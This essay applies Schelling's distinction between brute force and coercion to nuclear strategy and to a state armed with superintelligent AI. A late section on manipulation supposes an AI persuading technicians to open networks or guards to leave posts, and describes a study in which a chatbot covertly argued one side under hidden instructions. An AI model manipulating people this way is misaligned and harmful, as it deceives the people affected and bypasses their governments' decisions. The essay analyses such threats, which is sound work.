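# The power to hurt and taking by force: Schelling's distinction and advanced AI

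## Schelling's contrast between taking something and making someone give it up

The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt in the 1960s, when military strategists were still arguing over what nuclear weapons were good for. Brute force achieves an aim by overcoming or bypassing an opponent's strength, whatever the opponent chooses to do. The power to hurt is the ability to inflict pain or loss. Inflicting it gains nothing directly, but threatening it can influence an opponent's choices. Schelling saw nuclear weapons mainly as a means of hurting. His distinction now bears on a dispute about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state with such AI could take what it wanted from a nuclear-armed rival by force, the rival's ability to hurt might not protect it.

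Schelling (1921–2016) worked on the Marshall Plan in Europe and then in the White House before he turned to research. He shared the 2005 Nobel economics prize for using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain conflict and cooperation (Nobel Prize, *Thomas C. Schelling*). According to the prize announcement, as quoted by Indiana University, an earlier book of his showed that a capability to retaliate can be more useful than an ability to resist attack. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) examined more broadly how military force works as bargaining power. The book's first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, opens with the distinction between taking something and making someone give it up.

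### Two things force can do

Schelling starts from diplomacy, which he defines as bargaining. Each party controls something the other wants, and each can do better by compromise or exchange than by ignoring the other's wishes. Even bitter enemies can bargain if both want to avoid damage. But he observes that a country with enough military force relative to its opponent's may not need to bargain. It can repel, expel, occupy, seize, disarm, confine or exterminate. To do so, it has to reckon with the opponent's strength, skill and ingenuity, but it can ignore the opponent's wishes.

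Force can also hurt people. Traditional military science treated the suffering in war as incidental, but Schelling proposed to treat it as an instrument in its own right. Hurting someone neither takes nor protects territory. It destroys value without transferring any, so unless the motive is revenge or sport, its only purpose can be to change what somebody does. Schelling distinguishes hurting from forcible action by what each can be used against. Forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as armies, but hurting, or threatening to hurt, requires a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose.

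In this vocabulary, coercion means changing someone's decision by threatening harm that they can avoid by complying. Compliance is whatever the opponent must do, or refrain from doing, for the coercer to achieve their aim. A robber who breaks open a safe uses brute force. A robber who points a gun at the manager until the manager opens it may leave with the same money, but this is coercion because the robber needed the manager to act.

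Schelling illustrates the contrast with two strategies that the historian Lynn Montross attributed to Genghis Khan. Early in his career, the Khan killed those he defeated because he believed they could never become friends and that his safety required their death. Killing them removed the danger regardless of what they wanted. Later he made captives, including women, children and old men, march ahead of his army, so that defenders who resisted would kill them first. Schelling calls hostages the power to hurt in its purest form. The captives' deaths would have gained the Khan nothing, and they were useful to him only for what the defenders would give up to keep them alive.

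Taking something by force differs from making someone give it up in purpose and effect more than in weaponry. The same raid can serve either purpose, and real campaigns often mix the two. Either approach can involve using force or only threatening it. A commander may burn a village to coerce the next one through fear, and may also threaten an assault that would succeed by strength alone.

### How the two differ

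A planner who relies on brute force studies the enemy's strength, such as the number of troops, the position of the reserves and the thickness of the walls. What the defenders love or dread matters only as far as it affects how well they fight. A coercer has to know what they love or dread, because the coercive use of the power to hurt is, in Schelling's words, "the very exploitation of enemy wants and fears". He compares a tank with an ordinary car at an intersection. The tank can push through regardless of what other drivers want, while the driver of the car has to hope that the others value their own cars and limbs and, Schelling adds in passing, that the other vehicle has somebody in it.

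The ability to hurt also differs from strength in that it is not cancelled by an equal ability on the other side. An army's strength matters mainly relative to the opposing army's, so if both double in size, neither is obviously closer to winning. But if two countries can burn each other's cities, having that ability does not make either country's own cities safer. Both sides can hurt each other even though they cannot both overpower each other, so a party that is hopelessly outmatched in strength may keep a good deal of leverage. Schelling's example is the Jewish insurgency in Palestine in the late 1940s, which could not expel the British but could cause enough pain and fear to eventually influence somebody's decision.

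Schelling adds the important qualification that an adversary's ability to retaliate affects how willing a state is to carry out its threat, and whether anyone believes that it would, even though it does not reduce the state's capacity to hurt. Two countries that can each destroy the other both have excellent reasons not to, and much of nuclear strategy is about this gap between capacity and willingness.

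The last difference is that brute force succeeds when someone uses it, while the power to hurt succeeds best when its owner never has to use it, because the victim gives in to avoid harm still to come. A hostage-taker who has killed the hostage has nothing left to trade. Successful coercion is therefore easy to overlook. Denmark came through the Second World War virtually unharmed by European standards, yet Schelling insists that violence made the Danes submit. The same difference applies to prisons. If jail is meant to keep criminals out of mischief by locking them up, its success is measured by how many people are inside, but if it is meant to frighten people out of crime, its success is measured by how few have to go in.

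Schelling concedes that a state often has to hurt someone to show that it can and will. Even then, the damage influences others only by making them expect more.

### What coercion needs

In Schelling's account, a threat of harm works only if the victim anticipates the harm, the harm depends on what the victim does, compliance averts it, and the two sides' interests are not wholly opposed.

Making a victim expect the threatened harm is harder than it sounds, because carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, described this as the built-in implausibility of threats. The victim can see that punishing would hurt the threatener and perhaps be irrational, and so may doubt that it will happen. Even a threat of terrible harm is ineffective if the victim does not believe it.

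The harm must also be contingent on what the victim does. The victim needs to know which conduct will bring it on and which will prevent it, and may also need to be told what the coercer does *not* want. The coercer must also provide what later writers call assurance, a promise, spoken or not, that the harm won't come if the victim gives in. In the book's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling points out that the warning "One more step and I shoot" works only with the unspoken promise not to shoot if the other person stops. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. In a footnote, Schelling describes meeting the same problem at home, when he tried to keep one child in line with vague hints of his anger and another child ruined the threat by pointing out that Daddy was mad already.

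Coercion is a kind of bargain, so it requires that the two sides' interests not be completely opposed. If one side wanted most of all to hurt the other, it would simply do so. Coercion can work when the coercer would gain much more from the victim's compliance than from the victim's suffering, and the victim would rather comply than suffer. Both are then better off if the victim gives way than if the coercer carries out the threat, and even extortionists share this limited common interest with the people they extort.

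Scholars have studied assurance much less than credible threats, and Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that this neglect helps explain why coercion by strong states so often fails. By the counts he cites, American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, and stronger states in general have got what they demanded in only 36 percent of cases. These rates may understate the power of threats, because states that expect to lose a confrontation may give way before anyone threatens them, leaving mostly stubborn states in the counts. His case histories are better evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its programme for weapons of mass destruction and let inspectors in, though it never told them everything. Over the decade, its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the economic sanctions. According to captured records, Saddam Hussein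 told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose to do without the inspectors.

Pauly traces fears of this kind to several sources. The coercer may have other grievances and go on punishing for those. It may have allies, or a legislature, that want more than it does. Or it may learn something from the concession that leads it to make a new demand. Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a very strong state has less to stop it from punishing a victim who has already complied. They conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint, and support the argument with a survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imagined dispute with China. The logic is hard to fault, though an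 experiment on the public is only indirect evidence about how governments behave.

### What force cannot do alone

Coercion can fail in all these ways, but Schelling argues that even a state strong enough to use brute force has reason to coerce, because "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration" (*The Diplomacy of Violence*). Someone using only force can drag a horse to water, but cannot lead it there or make it drink.

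Schelling's other example is a technique of unarmed combat. A policeman can disable a man with a stunning or bone-breaking blow, but then he has to carry him to jail. It is easier to make the man walk there himself with a "come-along" hold, a grip that threatens pain or injury and gives relief for as long as he cooperates. The hold meets all four conditions because the man can feel what is coming, the harm depends on whether he resists, the pressure eases when he walks, and walking is better for him than a broken wrist.

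Collaboration in this sense covers much more than willing help. An army collaborates when it lays down its weapons, a garrison when it leaves as told, and a government when it orders its own officials to carry out the winner's terms. *The Art of Commitment* lists this last example among the things a threat can obtain and force cannot. Knowledge may be the clearest example of something that can't be taken without collaboration. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive keeps quiet and the mate laughs, because everyone there knows that a man with a cut throat can't tell them anything. The captain then puts the knife away and tries something else.

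Schelling is a little inconsistent about what force can achieve without the opponent's cooperation. At one point he suggests that almost anything beyond physical exclusion, expulsion or extermination requires the opponent to do something. But his opening list of what force can do also includes seizing, occupying, disarming and confining. The longer list is surely right, since soldiers who have beaten the guards can carry gold out of a vault without the owner's help. The principle that force can achieve an aim if no step requires the opponent to act is sounder than either list.

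The available tools partly determine which steps require such an act. A vet with a stomach tube can get water into a horse that refuses to drink. The boundary can therefore shift as techniques change, although a new technique for one task may not help with another, just as the tube will not make the horse pull a cart.

### The victim's calculation

A little arithmetic makes the difference between coercion and brute force exact. Ellsberg set out the problem as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the outcome or punish. Pauly draws a decision tree that makes explicit a possibility many models leave out, namely that the coercer may punish even a victim who has complied. Four quantities are enough to capture both ideas:

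- *H* is the pain the coercer threatens.
- *q* is the probability that the victim will suffer it after refusing.
- *r* is the probability that the victim will suffer it after complying.
- *D* is the cost to the victim of complying.

Refusal costs the victim *qH* on average. Compliance costs *D* for certain, plus an average of *rH* in case the coercer punishes anyway. The victim does better to comply if *qH* is larger than *D* + *rH*, which rearranges to

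(*q* − *r*)*H* > *D*.

Suppose the threatened pain is 100, complying means a loss of 10, and the victim puts the chance of punishment after refusal at 0.3. Let *r* be the chance, in the victim's estimate, of being punished even after complying. If the victim fully trusts the assurance, *r* is 0. The expected loss is then 30 from refusing and 10 from complying, so the victim complies. If *r* is instead 0.25, the expected loss from complying rises to 10 + 25 = 35, and the victim refuses even though the threat and the demand haven't changed. With these figures, the threat gives the victim no reason to comply once *r* reaches 0.2, because complying is then at least as bad as refusing.

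A coercer in that position could threaten something worse, but with *r* at 0.25 the pain would have to exceed 200 before the victim gave in, and if *r* equalled *q* no amount of pain would be enough. Becoming more powerful may not help either, as Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue. Suppose new weapons raise *q* from 0.3 to 0.6, and the victim, seeing how little now restrains the coercer, raises *r* from 0.25 to 0.55. The gap is still 0.05, so the victim still refuses.

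Schelling's conditions all appear in the inequality. Anticipation requires *q* to be well above zero in the victim's mind, contingency requires *q* to exceed *r*, and assurance keeps *r* low. The condition about interests appears twice, because *D* has to be smaller than the pain and a coercer who enjoyed inflicting pain would push *r* up towards *q*. *The Art of Commitment* counts prestige, reputation and self-respect, along with the thing handed over, in what the victim loses by complying, which is why a humiliating demand can fail where a quieter one would have worked.

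The rule is only a sketch because it treats the victim as one person who weighs average outcomes, and Schelling warns that a government does not reach decisions as an individual does. He thought that some of Hitler's generals could be coerced, though Hitler could not, but the generals lacked the organisation to act.

The calculation for brute force is different. A state trying to seize a prize worth *V* has a chance *p* of succeeding, which depends on the two sides' relative strength, and expects to lose *C* in the fighting. Leaving everything else aside, it gains by attacking if *pV* > *C*. If the prize is worth 50, the chance of success is 0.8 and the expected loss is 20, then *pV* is 40 and the state gains by attacking. The victim's choice between complying and refusing is not part of this calculation. The quantities *q*, *r* and *D* drop out because the attacker demands nothing and doesn't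 need to be believed or trusted. The defender's courage still matters, but only because it lowers *p* or raises *C*.

### Deterrence and the nuclear terms

That calculation leaves out the harm the defender can do to the attacker in return. If the defender can hurt back, the attacker is in the position the victim was in earlier, and must compare the net gain it would give up by holding back, 20 in the example, with the added harm it risks by attacking. Suppose the harm is 1,000, and the attacker sees a 0.05 chance of suffering it if it attacks and a 0.01 chance if it doesn't. Attacking then adds (0.05 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 40 in expected harm. This is more than 20, so the attacker does better to hold back, even though the defender is no stronger in battle than before.

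Deterrence is a threat meant to stop an opponent from acting. Compellence, a word Schelling introduced because he could find no better one, is a threat meant to make an opponent act. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, forever if need be, since the next step is up to the opponent. A state that wants to compel usually has to start something that will stop only when the opponent acts, and it has to set a deadline. It must also persuade the opponent that one concession will not lead to another demand. Deterrence needs assurance too, though people forget this more easily. A country that believes it will be attacked whatever it does has a reason to strike first.

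Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing an attack. It is a form of the power to hurt and does almost nothing for defence. Schelling remarks that killing a hundred million people would be useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially if the killing came afterwards. If second-strike capability prevents an attack, it does so because the potential attacker expects retaliation.

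A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy or paralyse a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. It is brute force aimed at the rival's power to hurt, and it lowers the chance of retaliation physically, without changing anybody's mind. Schelling allowed for the possibility in 1966, writing that two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, yet only the slower one need die. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of the race to build superintelligence, also treats weakening a rival's ability to retaliate as a requirement for a decisive military advantage. Its conditions for the first state with superintelligence to gain that advantage include a very sudden leap in military capability and AI that undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

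## Cases that do not fit neatly on either side

Several of Schelling's own examples are harder to classify than cracking a safe or holding a hostage, because the weapons and the damage do not show whether someone is taking a thing or coercing its owner.

### Purpose and levels of decision

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling contrasts two ways of fighting the Comanches. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make the survivors behave was coercion. The suffering might have looked much the same either way, but the attackers' purpose was different.

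The battle of Verdun in 1916 is harder to classify because its purpose is unclear. The Germans saw it as feeding French soldiers into a meatgrinder. It was brute force if they wanted to remove the French infantry as a military obstacle, and coercion if they wanted to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unbearable, so that surrender would come as a relief. Schelling leaves the question open and notes the same vagueness about blockades in the two world wars. Their supporters argued both that a blockade would make war unendurable for civilians and that it would deprive armies of supplies, and they didn't need to choose between these aims as long as either result was welcome.

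Purpose alone is therefore an unreliable test. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of why bombing does or does not make governments give in, the political scientist Robert Pape defines coercion by the decision the target faces rather than by what the attacker intends. The Allies in the Second World War expected no surrender short of decisive victory, yet Italy surrendered in September 1943, when they held only a small part of its mainland. Pape counts this as successful coercion even though nobody had planned it. His rule is easier to apply because historians can usually establish what a government gave up, and when, more easily than what its enemy intended.

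The distinction still doesn't specify whose decision counts. During the early raids on London in 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. For them, the bombs were pure violence, and anyone who fled was giving way to it. But a few casualties were not going to change the government's policy. For Churchill, the same bombs hindered the war effort by making people late for work or afraid to go. Similarly, on a battlefield, fear coerces the soldiers who throw down their rifles, while their general has fewer soldiers but hasn't changed his mind.

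An act of brute force can also be part of coercion. The historian Tami Davis Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, points out that bombing an airfield is brute force for the people underneath, who cannot influence it, but can also serve as a warning to their government. An event is force or coercion only in relation to somebody's decision, so an analyst has to specify whose decision they mean.

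### Coercion by threatening to win

Besides threatening pain, a state can try to change an opponent's mind by showing that the opponent's resistance will fail. Strategists call the threat of pain punishment and this second method denial. The political scientist Glenn Snyder used both terms in the title of a 1959 study of deterrence, and in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) he tried to combine deterring an attack and defending against one in a single theory. A country deters by punishment if a would-be attacker fears retaliation, and by denial if the attacker expects the tanks and minefields in its way to make an invasion fail.

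Pape applies the same pair of ideas to compellence, for which he uses the word coercion. He writes the value of resisting as

*R* = *p*(*B*) × *B* − *p*(*C*) × *C*.

*B* is the benefit the target hopes to gain or keep, and *p*(*B*) is the chance that resisting will secure it. *C* is the cost of resisting, and *p*(*C*) is the chance of suffering that cost. The target gives way when *R* falls below zero.

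Suppose a province is worth 50 to the state that holds it, the state has a 0.8 chance of keeping it by fighting, and fighting will certainly cost 25. Then *R* is 40 − 25 = 15, and the state fights. An enemy relying on punishment would have to raise the cost above 40 to make it surrender. An enemy relying on denial could instead make preparations that cut the state's chance of success to 0.4. *R* would then be 20 − 25 = −5, and the state would do better to hand the province over.

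But denial still depends on some pain. If fighting on caused none, a state in a hopeless position would lose nothing by continuing, and *R* would never fall below zero. Surrender can also cause harm, and Pape expects a state to fight on without hope if it believes that surrender would bring genocide or the destruction of its institutions.

Pape tested this theory on 33 strategic air campaigns and found that conventional bombing, when it worked, usually worked through denial, and that punishment rarely worked. His best-known comparison is between two American bombing campaigns against North Vietnam. The campaign of 1965 to 1968 failed to make the North end its insurgency in the South. The bombing of 1972 helped bring about a ceasefire, though it killed fewer civilians. By then, North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla warfare, which bombing could do little to stop, to a conventional invasion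 that needed fuel, trucks and massed troops. The comparison supports denial, but less clearly than Pape suggests, because the demand had also changed. The ceasefire let the North keep the territory it already occupied in the South, so it had less to lose by agreeing.

The Kosovo war of 1999 shows more directly how the capacity to take can work as a threat. NATO bombed Serbia for weeks, and Slobodan Milosevic gave up control of Kosovo before any ground invasion. In a later article, *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape concedes that this is the one case in a century where punishing civilians may have worked, but he thinks fear of invasion explains it better. NATO had put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and widened supply roads in Albania, and the former Russian prime minister Viktor Chernomyrdin, who met Milosevic, said publicly that NATO had a plan for a ground operation. Daniel Byman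 and Matthew Waxman, whom Biddle quotes, agree more cautiously that the threat of ground forces was ambiguous but helped.

Denial seems hard to fit into Schelling's distinction, which ties coercion to the power to hurt and brute force to strength. Pape reads Kosovo as a case where coercion worked through strength. Denial might therefore seem to need its own category, halfway between the two.

Schelling has a good reply, and most of it is already in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. He notes that some forcible actions involve so much violence that threatening them can be enough. He also says that when nobody doubts who would win, the stronger side may be able to skip the fighting and go straight to bargaining, as Hitler did with Austria. The target of a denial threat still makes a choice, and it does so to avoid losing lives and money in a hopeless fight. Denial is therefore a form of coercion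 that threatens brute force. The distinction between brute force and coercion still holds, but Schelling's habit of equating coercion with the power to hurt is mistaken, because whether an aim depends on the opponent's choice is a separate question from what the opponent fears if it refuses.

A government that hands over a province to a much stronger neighbour may do so only to avoid a defeat, so its compliance does not prove that the neighbour needed its cooperation to take the province. Pape argues that the best way to win concessions without a decisive victory is to demonstrate the ability to achieve one. But he also argues that a military plan that depends on surprise has no coercive value, because the attacker cannot use it to threaten the target. A state with a secret means of overpowering its rival may therefore have to choose between using it and threatening to use it.

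### Where the line blurs in practice

Pape admits that coercion by denial shades into ordinary war, since both present the target with military failure. He draws the line at the point where a government can no longer organise resistance. Germany had passed that point by early May 1945, so the Allies defeated it by brute force. Japan had not passed it in August, so its surrender counts as a success for coercion. Sometimes the two differ very little. In 1991, Iraq's plan for keeping Kuwait was to inflict thousands of casualties on any army that attacked. To convince Iraq that this modest plan would fail, its enemies had to destroy almost as much of its army as they would have to beat it outright. Pape later wrote in *Hammer and Anvil* that coercing an enemy, even when it works, is seldom much quicker or cheaper than defeating it outright.

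Coercion overlaps with war, and *Air Power Meets Clausewitz* (Mendes, 2019) questions whether the two differ fundamentally. The distinction still matters when the target refuses. A coalition that has only bombed Iraq's army needs Iraq to order a withdrawal, but one that has also assembled its own army can drive the Iraqis out. This happened in Kuwait, where the same campaign moved from coercion to brute force within weeks.

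Many officers dislike the vocabulary for describing such campaigns. Biddle, who taught at the US Army War College, reports that they don't see themselves as bargaining with enemies and bristle at the idea of needing an enemy's cooperation. To them, "coercion" sounds like blackmail, and "brute force" suggests indiscriminate, primal violence, the opposite of what professional soldiers believe they do. Biddle prefers "forcible action", a phrase Schelling also used. It has the advantage of covering bloodless seizures as well as massacres.

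Her account rests on years of teaching rather than a survey, but official documents show the same confusion. American joint doctrine used the terms "annihilation" and "erosion", which match Schelling's pair only roughly. One unpublished revision even used "compellence" to mean brute force. Biddle thinks this confusion does practical harm. The doctrine recommended erosion for limited aims that the enemy would eventually accept, and she traces several American failures to the assumption that a stake limited for the coercer must also be limited for the target. North Vietnam did not see its stake as limited, and it eventually coerced the United States by making victory require greater sacrifices than the United States would accept.

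### Conquest as a way into coercion

Brute force and coercion can also follow one another. Schelling takes an example from the Greek soldier and writer Xenophon, who fought in Asia Minor under a Persian commander. The army first had to scatter the enemy's soldiers and occupy their land. But the commander wanted the inhabitants to submit, not their land. He burned the villages, then sent prisoners into the hills to warn the remaining inhabitants that he would burn their villages too, and destroy their crops, unless they came down and submitted. Schelling calls the military victory only the "price of admission", because the commander got what he wanted through the threat that followed.

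The United States likewise took Mexico City by force in 1847 and then traded it for everything it wanted from the war, including territory that its army might not have been able to seize and hold directly. Caesar, as governor of Gaul, sometimes had to fight through armed men before he could punish a tribe and sometimes met almost no opposition. He preferred to keep several hundred hostages from the unreliable tribes, so that he could threaten those tribes without marching against them. Schelling concludes that even a war fought cleanly between armies decides which side will be able to threaten civilians with violence afterwards.

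Pape objects to counting these bargains as coercion. The victor has already borne the losses of the war and can hurt a defenceless people with little effort or risk, so threats at that stage nearly always succeed, and we learn little from them about targets that can fight back. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a study of bombing. But although the conquest was brute force, the villagers' submission was still coerced, because the commander needed them to walk down from the hills, and they could have stayed there and starved.

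### Getting compliance without force

Schelling classified uses of force, but people also get their way without it. An inducement is an offer that leaves anyone who declines it no worse off than before. Don Corleone's "offer he can't refuse" in *The Godfather*, which Biddle uses as an example, is a threat because refusing it brings harm. Deception works through false beliefs. A forged order, for example, can get a garrison to leave its post without a threat or an assault. Persuasion gives people reasons and leaves the decision to them. Manipulation steers a decision by bypassing a person's judgement, for instance by playing on their loneliness or overwhelming them with claims they cannot check.

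A highly persuasive AI would work by these last methods. It would still need somebody to act, but it wouldn't seize or threaten anything. Manipulation is therefore a third route, distinct from both brute force and coercion, and it escapes some of the limits on each. It can obtain collaboration, which brute force cannot. It also doesn't require the victim to understand a demand and prefer complying, as coercion does, and it often works better if the victim doesn't notice it.

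There is now good evidence about how strong the route is with ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

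The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The total number of checkable claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners were largely unable to tell which claims were false. So persuasion and deception can be hard to separate in practice, even for the person being persuaded. Most of the effect also wore off, with a shift of 12.9 points shrinking to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

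These volunteers had agreed to have the conversation, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, some of their 3,160 participants had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to attempt it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to steer people towards basic income, 40 percent of the group never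 had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned it.

The stakes in both experiments were far lower than in a conflict between states, where a government would be giving up territory or weapons and would have advisers telling it not to. The experiments also cannot establish what a superintelligence could persuade a minister to do. But they do show that persuasion has a weakness brute force lacks, because it works only if the target is listening, and a target who walks away from the conversation suffers nothing for it.

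The weakness matters less if the AI doesn't need to persuade the government. Suppose it convinces a technician to open a network, or a border guard to leave a post. The technician and the guard have complied, but their government has decided nothing, and for the government the result is much like a break-in. Churchill's relation to the Londoners was similar, except that here nobody needs to frighten anyone. An AI that could win over enough subordinates might bypass the government's choice, but it would still depend on the choices of individual people.

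### Two questions for any case

Once it is clear whose decision is at issue, we can sort most cases by asking what the other side must do for the aim to be achieved and what happens if it refuses.

| Method | What must the other side do? | What happens if it refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | A strong enough attacker succeeds anyway |
| Punishment | Comply | It suffers, and the coercer still lacks what it wanted |
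| Denial | Comply before it has lost | It loses anyway, at a higher cost |
| Inducement | Accept an offer | It goes without the reward |
| Persuasion, deception or manipulation | Act on what it has come to believe or feel | Nothing happens to it |

The answers should describe what would really happen, not what the threatener claims would happen. A state that announces an unstoppable invasion but lacks the troops is coercing by deception, and it will fail if the target calls its bluff.

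An operation often requires the victim's compliance at some steps but not at others. A state can use brute force to wreck a rival's AI project by sabotage, but it needs the rival's compliance if it wants the rival not to rebuild. The same is true of a fait accompli, a limited gain seized so quickly that the other side has no time to resist. The attacker can take the ground without the victim's compliance, but may be able to keep it only if the victim decides not to fight for it. Anyone who claims that a state could get what it wants without its rival's compliance therefore has to show that no step requires it, including the steps after the seizure.

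## Why nuclear weapons coerce better than they conquer

For most of history, an army had to win before it could do much harm to the enemy's people, and Schelling's view of nuclear weapons in *The Diplomacy of Violence* starts from this point. In the First World War, German soldiers could not turn their bayonets on French civilians until they had beaten the Allied troops in between, and the Allies could not reach German civilians either. A shallow advance reached too few people to matter, and a deep one usually wrecked the defending army and ended the fighting anyway. Only the winner could hurt the other side's people, so when a Greek or Roman army killed a city's men and sold everyone else into slavery, the losers could not do the same in return.

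Aircraft only partly changed this order. Bombers in the Second World War could fly past armies, but in Europe their explosives could not hurt a country badly enough or soon enough to make defeating its forces unnecessary. Germany's V-2 rocket could reach London, but Schelling judged that it lacked "a punitive payload worth carrying".

### The reversed sequence

With nuclear weapons, Schelling writes, a state can do "monstrous violence to the enemy without first achieving victory". A state that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy its opponent's cities, so winning there no longer keeps a country safe. Leaders who felt sure of victory used to go to war willingly, sometimes enthusiastically, but Schelling thinks this has ended. Mass destruction may even come before victory. If a state can destroy the enemy's forces only by destroying most of the enemy's country, it kills the civilians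 it could have held hostage before it wins, and it can no longer offer to spare them in exchange for anything.

Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to taking things. Schelling observes that nobody expected the Russians to seize Chicago or Hawaii, even though they clearly could devastate both. The Americans likewise could not conquer Russia and use its economy unless they could frighten the Russians into complying. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) make the same point about smaller prizes in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. A nuclear strike might remove the troops guarding a disputed city, but it could easily ruin the city too, and nuclear weapons cannot rescue a hostage or hold a province. They can serve as brute force in some cases, such as destroying hardened targets, but states rarely need to use them this way to get what they want.

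### Hiroshima as a threat

Schelling treats the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the great exception to how the Second World War was fought. Destroying two industrial cities gave the United States a small military gain, but the bombs' main effect was shock and the promise of more. Their political target was the survivors in Tokyo. After Hiroshima, President Truman warned that more atomic bombs would follow unless Japan surrendered. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) therefore count the episode as a nuclear compellent threat, a demand for change backed by a threat to use nuclear weapons, and as one of only three such threats that plausibly succeeded.

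Yet Hiroshima only partly reversed the old sequence. Schelling acknowledges that American forces had to fight their way across the Pacific before their bombers could reach Japan. By August 1945 they had also cut off Japan's shipping and were preparing to invade, and the Soviet Union entered the war between the two atomic bombings. Pape attributes the surrender mostly to Japan's military vulnerability, which he treats as coercion by denial, and little to the bombing of cities, which he treats as punishment. Either way the surrender was coerced, but the case is weak evidence that nuclear punishment can succeed without a nearly complete conventional victory behind it.

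### Speed and control

Schelling thinks the United States could have exterminated Japan's population without nuclear weapons. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and ordinary bombs, blockade, invasion and deliberately spread disease would have been enough. He remarks that even an ice pick would do against people who cannot defend themselves. He therefore doesn't think nuclear weapons are new because of how many people they can kill. The Americans had no reason to exterminate the Japanese, and they also lacked the persistence to go on killing for months after the fury of war had passed.

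Nuclear weapons remove the need for persistence. A catastrophic war could now start and finish in the time a person can stay awake, which leaves little room for second thoughts. A few people at the centre, or even computer programs, might control most of it. This speed also means that both sides have to decide on restraint before they know the outcome of the fighting. In earlier wars, the period of greatest potential violence came after one side's defeat, and the two sides could prevent that violence by negotiating a surrender.

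Schelling is careful not to claim that a slower war makes people wise. The governments that fought the First World War had four years to reconsider their aims but kept fighting.

Schelling's discussion of a speech by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, shows how far the change went. In June 1962 McNamara proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should attack the enemy's forces and spare its cities, so that the enemy would have a reason to spare American cities. He described this as much like conventional strategy. Schelling approved of the idea but thought the description quite wrong. Armies had concentrated on each other in the world wars because they could not do anything decisive to the enemy nation until they had dealt with its forces. Under McNamara's plan, the United States could destroy the cities at any moment but would hold off to keep them as hostages. The strikes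 on missiles and airfields might be brute force, but the plan as a whole depended on the Soviet leaders deciding to show the same restraint.

### When the faster gun wins

After explaining the difference that nuclear weapons make, Schelling warns that this difference may not hold. If one side can destroy the other's weapons, or the aircraft and missiles that carry them, a surprise attack might remove the means of retaliation. He compares this to a fight between two gunfighters, only the slower of whom has to die. Less deadly guns might produce more caution, he adds, because a wounded man could fire back. The bomb's efficiency makes retaliation terrible, but it could also make nuclear weapons "ideal for starting war", as Schelling puts it, if they can suddenly eliminate the other side's ability to shoot back.

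Vulnerable weapons are dangerous even between governments that would both prefer peace. Each knows that it might lose its arsenal by waiting, and each knows that the other knows this. This makes it much harder for either government to hold back during a false alarm.

Schelling also imagines the opposite extreme, in which nuclear weapons are impossible to destroy and a country can drop only one bomb a day. Neither side would have any reason to hurry. The war would resemble a terrorist campaign on an enormous scale, with time between bombs to bargain over stopping. The two imagined worlds have the same weapons but differ in whether those weapons can survive an attack and how fast either side has to use them.

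So whether nuclear weapons serve mainly as instruments of coercion depends on which sides have a second-strike capability. If both have it, the weapons mostly give each side the power to hurt the other, but if only one does, that side can use the same warheads as brute force, because a disarming strike doesn't require the victim's compliance as long as the victim fails to fire in time. A successful strike would also restore the old sequence, in which the attacker, like Xenophon's Persian commander, first defeats the enemy's forces and then threatens a population that can no longer hit back.

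*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several recent studies that found states constantly tried to undermine the survivability of their rivals' forces. These studies challenge the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that rational governments need not worry about the relative size of their arsenals once those arsenals can survive an attack. Such efforts don't prove that a disarming strike was ever feasible, but they suggest that governments took the gunfighter's problem seriously.

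### The balance of resolve

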